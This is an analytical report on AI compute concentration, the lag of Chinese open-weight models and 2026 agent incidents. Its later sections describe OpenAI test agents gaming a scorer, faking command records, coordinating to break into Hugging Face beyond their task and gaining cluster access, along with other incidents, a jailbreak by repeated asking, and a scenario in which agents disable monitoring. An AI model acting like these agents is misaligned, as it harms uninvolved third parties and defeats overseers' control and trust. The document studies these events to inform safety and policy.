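In the Oxford paper *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) gave different figures, writing that the United States "controls" about 75% of global AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. These shares probably come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a dataset of known AI supercomputers that covered an estimated 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025. If so, they describe a sample of large, publicly reported machines at an earlier date, while the customs figures are meant to cover every advanced chip. The Oxford shares also leave only 5% for Britain, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else outside the three blocs. The customs estimate leaves 18% for all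 countries other than the United States and China, which seems more plausible given how many data centres Asia and the Gulf have built. The customs figures are therefore better for counting where chips have gone.

The Chinese numbers are the least certain in these datasets. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, advises reading them as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers scaled up the nearly 300,000 that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, assuming that roughly a quarter of smuggling comes to light. As a second approach, they multiplied the number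 of black-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle.

China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than OpenAI alone used. This total adds the median estimate of smuggled chips to the roughly 1.2 million that Chinese buyers acquired legally or at home. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow.

### The cost of entry

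The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, each called a FLOP. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate so far, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The seven largest known runs came from four companies: OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. The ranking is incomplete because about half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest, so Anthropic's absence from the top seven is weak evidence that its runs are small.

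By a rough calculation, a run of that size would take 300,000 H100s about three months. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision long common in training, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis that xAI opened in 2024, has the capacity of 300,000 H100s. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, along with part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Three months at that rent would cost under $4 billion.

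Several hundred companies could raise the $4 billion for a final training run, but the other costs keep the number of developers small. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final runs. A developer that wants revenue to pay for its next model also needs compute to serve customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Building a data centre takes even more money at the start than renting one, since a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion before it opens.

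OpenAI and Anthropic can spend this much because their revenue is high. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts their combined annualised revenue at $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI. The big cloud companies can draw on their other businesses, and in *AI's compute wars* (2026), Axios expected them to invest nearly $700 billion in AI during 2026.

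Developers must keep buying more chips to stay at the frontier because the supply keeps growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, though signs of a further slowdown since then are not statistically significant. The world's total stock about tripled in 2025, so a company that began that year with 3% of it and bought nothing would have ended with 1%. The same growth also makes any fixed amount of compute easier to get. Many more firms will be able to do a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in 2028 than can now, even if the frontier has moved well beyond it.

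### Who else could enter

A count of five American developers and a few Chinese ones understates how many organisations have enough chips. The median estimates for the five leading developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip sellers had delivered about 20 million by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them; if it took six months, about 12 million were running and the five used about half. Epoch AI tentatively judges that the five probably used less than half.

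Between six and ten million H100-equivalents were therefore used for other work. This included choosing posts for social media feeds, serving open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and running jobs for thousands of cloud customers. In theory, these chips could support about twenty runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's at the same time, and possibly over thirty, but an owner that wanted to become a frontier developer would have to turn away some of this business.

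Some chip owners are well placed to enter frontier AI development. Microsoft and Amazon already have internal AI divisions, though Epoch AI thinks these are much less advanced than the ones at Google and Meta. CoreWeave probably owned more chips than xAI at the end of 2025. Governments could also enter together. Abecassis and colleagues think a mid-sized economy has little hope of building frontier AI alone, but several could manage it by pooling their data centres and recruiting scientists. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

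Claim 3 is therefore right about the present but less certain about the near future. Five American companies and a handful of Chinese ones are building such systems. Perhaps ten or twenty more organisations could assemble the chips within two years if they were willing to pay, but they would also need the staff and the methods. How far behind the leaders they would start, and how quickly they could follow, is a separate question.

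The number of developers may also fall without any agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% and grow a third faster than the industry each year, which gives them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't offer this as a forecast, and growth on that scale would require AI to speed up the economy. But it shows that today's spare capacity could disappear within a few years.

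The five developers are also not fully independent of one another. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic. Google competes with Anthropic but also rents chips to it and profits if it succeeds. SpaceX rents chips to both Anthropic and Google. In the race model, shared ownership should lower enmity, because a company loses less when a rival it partly owns wins. Shared ownership also makes safety harder to enforce. A cloud company could in principle cut off a tenant that was taking reckless risks, but it would risk losing billions of dollars if it owned shares in that tenant.

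### Four properties that make compute governable

Even if twenty organisations could enter, an agreement might still cover them, provided someone could track the chips. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments could track compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects, and according to the paper, governments can detect large collections of them, count them and withhold them from particular users. The paper adds that a few companies dominate the supply chain.

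The largest sites have remained fairly easy to detect. A frontier training run needs thousands of connected chips and as much power as a town. In 2023 the world had about 140 data centres of the size class used to train GPT-4. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Outside analysts can usually name the owner and main user of the largest sites. Smaller sites are harder to identify, and Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres still covers a minority of the world's AI compute. Once a model exists, a copy can run on so few chips that nobody would notice, which is why Sastry and colleagues want rules on development as well as on use.

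The power to withhold chips has weakened most. Smugglers got about as much computing power into China as xAI had in total, even though the United States had tightened its export controls several times. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Political will can also change. Forkast reported that the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese firms in May 2026, and that the deals then stalled while they waited for clearance from Beijing. Still, the smuggled chips came to only about 3% of the world's stock, and the controls have kept China far from parity.

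An inspector who can walk through the building and read the specifications can count the chips. Counting from outside is less reliable, and the high estimate for smuggled chips is more than five times the low one. H100-equivalents are also becoming a less informative unit, because they measure peak arithmetic, while much of the work of running AI agents depends on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A limit written in H100-equivalents would have missed much of that increase.

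The supply chain's concentration looks the most durable of the four, at least upstream. Nvidia faces some pressure from other chip designers. Sastry and colleagues gave it over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, which excludes Google's chips. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in those chips in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second. But the American designers all depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025.

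China is building a second chip supply chain, with SMIC making logic chips and CXMT making memory, and export controls have given it more reason to move quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Because each Huawei chip is much weaker, Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches the same percentage with a higher estimate of Huawei's production. Much of Huawei's output still relies on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Chinese machines for advanced lithography are unlikely to arrive before 2030.

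Even a small share of the world's compute can still be dangerous. On paper, 880,000 H100-equivalents is more than SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and nearly three times what the calculation above requires for GPT-6 Astra. Real performance would be lower, since Huawei's software is less mature and its chips spend more time idle. Even so, controls on ASML, TSMC and the memory makers could cover nearly all new compute and still leave China with enough for a frontier developer, so any limit covering every developer would need China's consent.

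## Chinese open-weight models and how long a lead lasts

Chinese developers give away many of their best models. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the leaders' within a few months of the originals' release, it matters less that only a few companies could build the originals. Claim 3 therefore depends on how long a lead lasts, and a Chinese company's model release in January 2025 suggested that leads were short.

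### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company funded by a Chinese hedge fund, released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model, o1, the previous September and kept the method secret, but DeepSeek published its own. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. R1 cost users roughly a thirtieth as much as o1, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

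Most people remembered a different number, $5.6 million, from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it later turned into R1. This was the estimated cost of V3's final training run, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It noted that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, the cost of buying the chips and the extra training that produced R1.

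The number is believable for the one run it covered. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which means the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed, a normal rate. It was a mistake to compare that number with an American company's whole budget.

A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call. R1 also weakened plans like Aschenbrenner's, in which the leader uses part of a large lead to work on safety. A company with few chips had matched a secret method in about four months, so a leader could no longer count on secrecy to keep rivals a year behind. But R1 did not show that chips had stopped mattering. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo rather than money.

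### The gap in 2026

Raschka's comparison of 3 December 2026 uses an index that combines many tests on a scale that stays the same over time. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored highest among the open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

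When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open model. A model's gap is therefore smallest on the day it is released. Measured on release day, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on 1 December. These figures show no steady narrowing since 2024.

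Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model on its own general index and finds the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The test is lenient, because the open model needs to win in only 5% of the statistical resamples. If the test required a strictly higher score, the gap would be six months.

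Governments have concentrated on hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares these results with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on its cyber index.

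The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the American counterpart of UK AISI, also assessed GLM-5.2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds an estimate based on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person.

| Who measured | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
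| Epoch AI | General capability | The best available each day, January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | A trend across models, published September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

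All seven estimates fall between three and seven months. CAISI's and Epoch AI's results conflict on whether the gap is larger for hacking than for general ability.

### Why these figures can mislead

The comparisons cover only released models, and leading companies have stronger ones in house. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, its real lead is three months longer than the indexes show. Recursive self-improvement depends on the internal model, because a developer can use it for research before releasing it. Chinese companies hold models back too, but Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within eleven days of launch.

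Benchmarks also tend to overstate how capable open-weight models are. Epoch AI reports that these models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. The size of the gap with American models also depends on the test. On a test of command-line work, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's Sol scored 88.8. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much wider gap when it tested models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained the most serious form of control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

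Other factors make the gap look larger than it is. UK AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, but a determined attacker would. Open models also cost less to run. One attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker could afford nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2 for the same money.

Copying makes the gap harder to interpret. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Decoder's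 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for K3's weakness at hacking. That makes sense, since a model that refuses to write attacks gives a copier few examples to learn from. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying, the gap fairly measures what people can download today but not what those developers could build alone.

### How a capability gets cheaper

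Capability also spreads without copying, because developers keep finding better training methods. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. By Epoch AI's estimates, for example, V3 took less than a sixth of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, and scored seven points higher on the general index. If V3 had only equalled GPT-4, the compute needed would have fallen about 2.8-fold a year. It did better, so the true rate was higher, though some of the improvement may have come from copying.

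*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of a 3-fold to 60-fold fall each year. A thousandfold fall takes ln(1000) / ln(r) years, where r is the yearly factor. That is about 6.3 years at 3-fold and about 1.7 years at 60-fold.

GPT-6 Astra's training run would take 300,000 H100s about three months, by the rough calculation in the previous section. If the compute needed fell a thousandfold, 300 chips could do it in the same time, for less than $4 million in rent. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, that fall would take until around the end of 2032 at the slow rate and until spring 2028 at the fast one. Cheaper chips would make both dates earlier.

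The leaders use better algorithms too, so they could stay four months ahead. But if a certain level of capability is enough to design a pandemic virus, what matters is when hundreds of groups reach that level, however far ahead the leaders are by then. Many developers may therefore have dangerous AI even if only a few have the most capable AI.

Hacking already shows how this could happen. Software developers often publish a security fix before users receive it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the frontier, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in an offline test it used such fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

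### Barnett's closing window

Barnett asks whether governments that later wanted to restrain AI would still be able to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty introduced in the first section, and he models the restraint he has in mind on that treaty. Such restraint would ban training above a set amount of compute, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training cheaper. He describes fifteen ways governments could lose this option, sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

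| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of chips already sold; chip production spreads to more places | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less training compute or gain ability by running longer | Training across many small sites; failed limits on research | |
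| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive without human help | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more states, or the US and China go to war | Companies lobby against limits; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |

Everything in the first column is software or knowledge. A government can reverse a bad policy, but it cannot find every copy of a file or make researchers forget a method.

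The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, no authority can collect the copies. Safety training offers little protection, because anyone who has the weights can usually undo it. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, UK AISI's testers got it to comply without undoing its safety training, by asking again a few times.

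Barnett adds that a model needing 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, so governments that can monitor a hundred large data centres would also have to monitor every small server room.

Keeping the model private does not fully solve the problem. Training normally spreads copies across many chips and saves versions along the way, and a developer could secretly keep one. There is not yet a way to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Barnett concludes that an agreement must prevent the training of dangerous models, because limiting their use afterwards may be unworkable.

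A few stolen or downloaded copies may be less dangerous than this suggests, because a criminal with eight chips cannot run huge numbers of copies at once, as a company can. If the danger comes mainly from long or massive computation, large data centres would still be the place to monitor. Barnett accepts this for models that gain ability by running longer. The argument is less reassuring for biological weapons, where one good answer might be enough.

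Barnett also argues that governments should act early because nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance. On its own, that reasoning would justify acting at almost any date. His case is stronger because he mostly recommends modest steps, such as tracking chips, testing models and talking to China, and he thinks their drawbacks would be small. But he underestimates the drawbacks of one step, limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and steering those buyers to cloud services, which would make universities and start-ups more dependent on the companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

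### The case for open weights

Supporters of open models most want to avoid that dependence. Mozilla points to a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Commercial developers have little reason to serve either group.

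More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July that makes a broader case for open weights. The signatories argue that open weights let businesses keep their data on their own machines and change suppliers, and let outsiders look for faults. A few closed models, they say, would leave society with a few points of failure, and outsiders could not detect their faults. They concede that nobody can take released weights back and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

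Many signatories would profit from openness, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone and Microsoft and Amazon rent them out. That does not make their argument wrong. UK AISI, which sells nothing, lists several of the same benefits and adds that some safety research, including its own, is impossible without access to a model's weights.

Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models breached it in July, as the next section describes. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, said the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, calls this overstated. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital cannot change tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

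Biology is probably the hardest case for openness. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July, worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even with an effort like the American Covid vaccine programme. Software companies can send out a fix overnight, so lessons from open-source software may not apply to biology. Amodei also called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers must test the most capable models before release, a requirement that would not affect most open models. Releasing one of those few highly capable models is also a clear case of the unilateralist's curse.

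### Washington considers a ban

The launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 set off a political fight over Chinese open-weight models. US officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

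Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied on the other side, and their campaign produced the July letter, which OpenAI also signed. Amodei did not sign, but wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be among them. This seems right. A ban might have served the commercial aim of reducing Chinese developers' income, but it would not have affected copies already downloaded elsewhere.

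The administration backed off. Its voluntary August framework excluded open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the administration had blacklisted no Chinese developer over distillation, though other measures such as procurement bans were under way. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) recommends that the United States instead make safer open models a national priority. Ergo suggests that American companies can at least compete, but releasing safer models would not remove dangerous ones from the internet.

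### Would slowing the leaders slow everyone?

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project favour limits on American developers as a step towards an international agreement. They argue that such limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. They therefore disagree that a leader who slows down would lose the race to rivals only months behind.

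Amodei's account of distillation supports part of this. He thinks distillation can bring China within a few months of the frontier but not past it. If he is right, a short gap can make followers look stronger than they are. For example, Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but a follower that depends on copying would slow down before then.

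The main disagreement is over how much a follower would slow down if the leaders stopped. If the leaders stopped completely with a four-month lead, a follower that kept up its full speed alone would catch up in four months, and one that kept up half speed would take eight. The rough guess by Scher and colleagues of around six months, for a pause by the United States alone, corresponds to about two-thirds speed. In each case the follower would then move ahead, so a pause by one country would gain months rather than years. Chinese developers also have their own ideas, as V3 showed, and would not stop just because the leaders did.

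In October 2026 Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation, including a restriction on editing earlier parts of a conversation, a method copiers had used to extract the model's reasoning. These defences are now providing a partial test of how much copying matters. If it matters as much as Lifland and colleagues believe, Chinese models trained since then should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, had a gap of only 64 days, but Moonshot had probably done most of the training before the defences were in place.

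## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the danger from one developer's failure

A developer can harm outsiders with a model it never releases. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI did not notice for more than a week. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the break-in the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found. It is a small example of claim 2, that the harm from dangerous AI falls on people who had no say in building it. People disagree much more about whether it also supports claim 1, the forecast of an irreversible catastrophe.

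### What the agents did

OpenAI tested how good its models were at hacking with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in virtual computers that were meant to have no contact with the internet or with each other. Most of the trouble came from a research prototype about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. The prototype ran with fewer safeguards than customers get.

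Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks found each other while looking for ways to cheat.

The most detailed account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside a shared internal service. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

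METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automatic scorer. The Decoder had first reported, based on OpenAI's early statements, that they wanted to steal the test's answers. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

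The agents were well organised, if not always efficient. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but give the group information. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

Some agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." A second hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

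Agents also tampered with the records of their own work. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes METR found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out that it had missed more convincing fakes.

The damage was modest. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models the company hosts or the software it distributes. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and advise its users to replace theirs. The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and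 later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

### How it came to light

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with security software that uses language models to separate real warnings from noise. It cut off the intruders' access on 13 July and told the public three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the safety filters on commercial models blocked their requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran Z.ai's open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This is good evidence that defenders need open models, although Hugging Face said it was not an argument against safety measures on commercial ones.

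OpenAI's first alert came on 19 July, and the company announced its role on 21 July. It had missed earlier chances. In late May, an internal team had noticed both message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 5 July, the security team fixed an outage that agents had caused and unintentionally wiped an earlier version of the board. The leaders of that response did not know what the board was or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

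Hugging Face, its users and Modal's customer had not agreed to any of this. Hugging Face could tell the public that an attack had happened, but only OpenAI could explain why. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did. A more secretive company could have published much less, and outsiders would have had few ways to find out more.

METR's independence also had limits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR says its report notes every redaction important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It admits that while editing, it kept in mind that a report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and how training had produced the behaviour. METR is therefore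 a good source on what the agents did, but it did not judge how far OpenAI was to blame.

### Other incidents in 2026

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. In one case, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In another, a model used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) adds that the company had notified dozens of outside parties by late September.

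Such delays matter because affected outside organisations cannot limit the damage from a breach until they learn of it. All four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October happened in June, but the company did not know of three of them until August or September. It rated two of the four as critical.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The company's own mistake played a large part in one case from its hacking tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the instructions wrongly said that Claude had no internet access, so it treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise.

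The incidents at the two companies probably have a common cause. Developers train agents by rewarding them when an automatic grader accepts their work. If an agent cheats and the grader misses it, training makes cheating more likely next time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, thinks this happened at OpenAI, and OpenAI's review found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Every leading developer uses some version of this training method. That makes their failures correlated, so removing one or two developers would reduce the total risk by less than if they failed independently.

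### The limits of testing

A regulator who tested only the models on sale would probably have missed the danger in July. The Hugging Face attack came mostly from a prototype running with reduced safeguards, and even METR's investigators could not run that prototype themselves. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

Even a low rate of misbehaviour can be a problem at scale. If a model cheated in only 1% of its runs, ten thousand runs would produce about 100 cases, and OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in July. A single agent set up the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 others were using it.

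### From a hacked company to a catastrophe

In his essay, Amodei grants that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he argues that a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This worry led him to call for pacing, which a later section examines.

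The essay was published in September 2026, so the period he has in mind runs from about March to September 2027. He does not show how he arrived at this estimate. It assumes that capabilities will keep growing as fast as they have since the summer, and that alignment and security will not improve enough to compensate. Recent experience supports the first assumption, but the second is harder to defend as a forecast because the incident made companies spend more on alignment and security.

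A hijacked internet would be a disaster, but people could recover from it, so it would not be an existential catastrophe as defined in the first section. For it to become one, the agents would need somewhere to keep running where nobody could switch them off, and eventually control over something that could kill or subdue people. The most worrying possibility is that this starts inside the developer, since the July agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster. A more capable group that stayed hidden there might disable the monitoring and influence the training of its successors, while the company handed those successors more and more of its work. This scenario is coherent, but only its first step, gaining access to the developer's systems, resembles what happened in July.

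### The sceptics' case and the replies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the fullest alternative view. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent beings. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

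In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply this view to the Hugging Face attack. They regard the attack mainly as a security failure, because OpenAI did not take adequate precautions and known methods would have prevented it. They would put extra money into control before alignment. Control means the restrictions and monitoring that keep an agent from doing harm, whatever goal it is pursuing. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do.

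OpenAI's tests support Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the July attack. In an evaluation it built after the attack, running a model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That result probably overstates how well the system would have worked, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident. The July agents also made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, and the system will catch less if later agents do. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that control is not a solved problem and will keep pace with capabilities only if companies invest in it.

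They are optimistic because of what they call the continuity hypothesis. Agents' misbehaviour became obvious and widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was small. If dangers generally appear in this order, society can correct its mistakes while they still do little harm.

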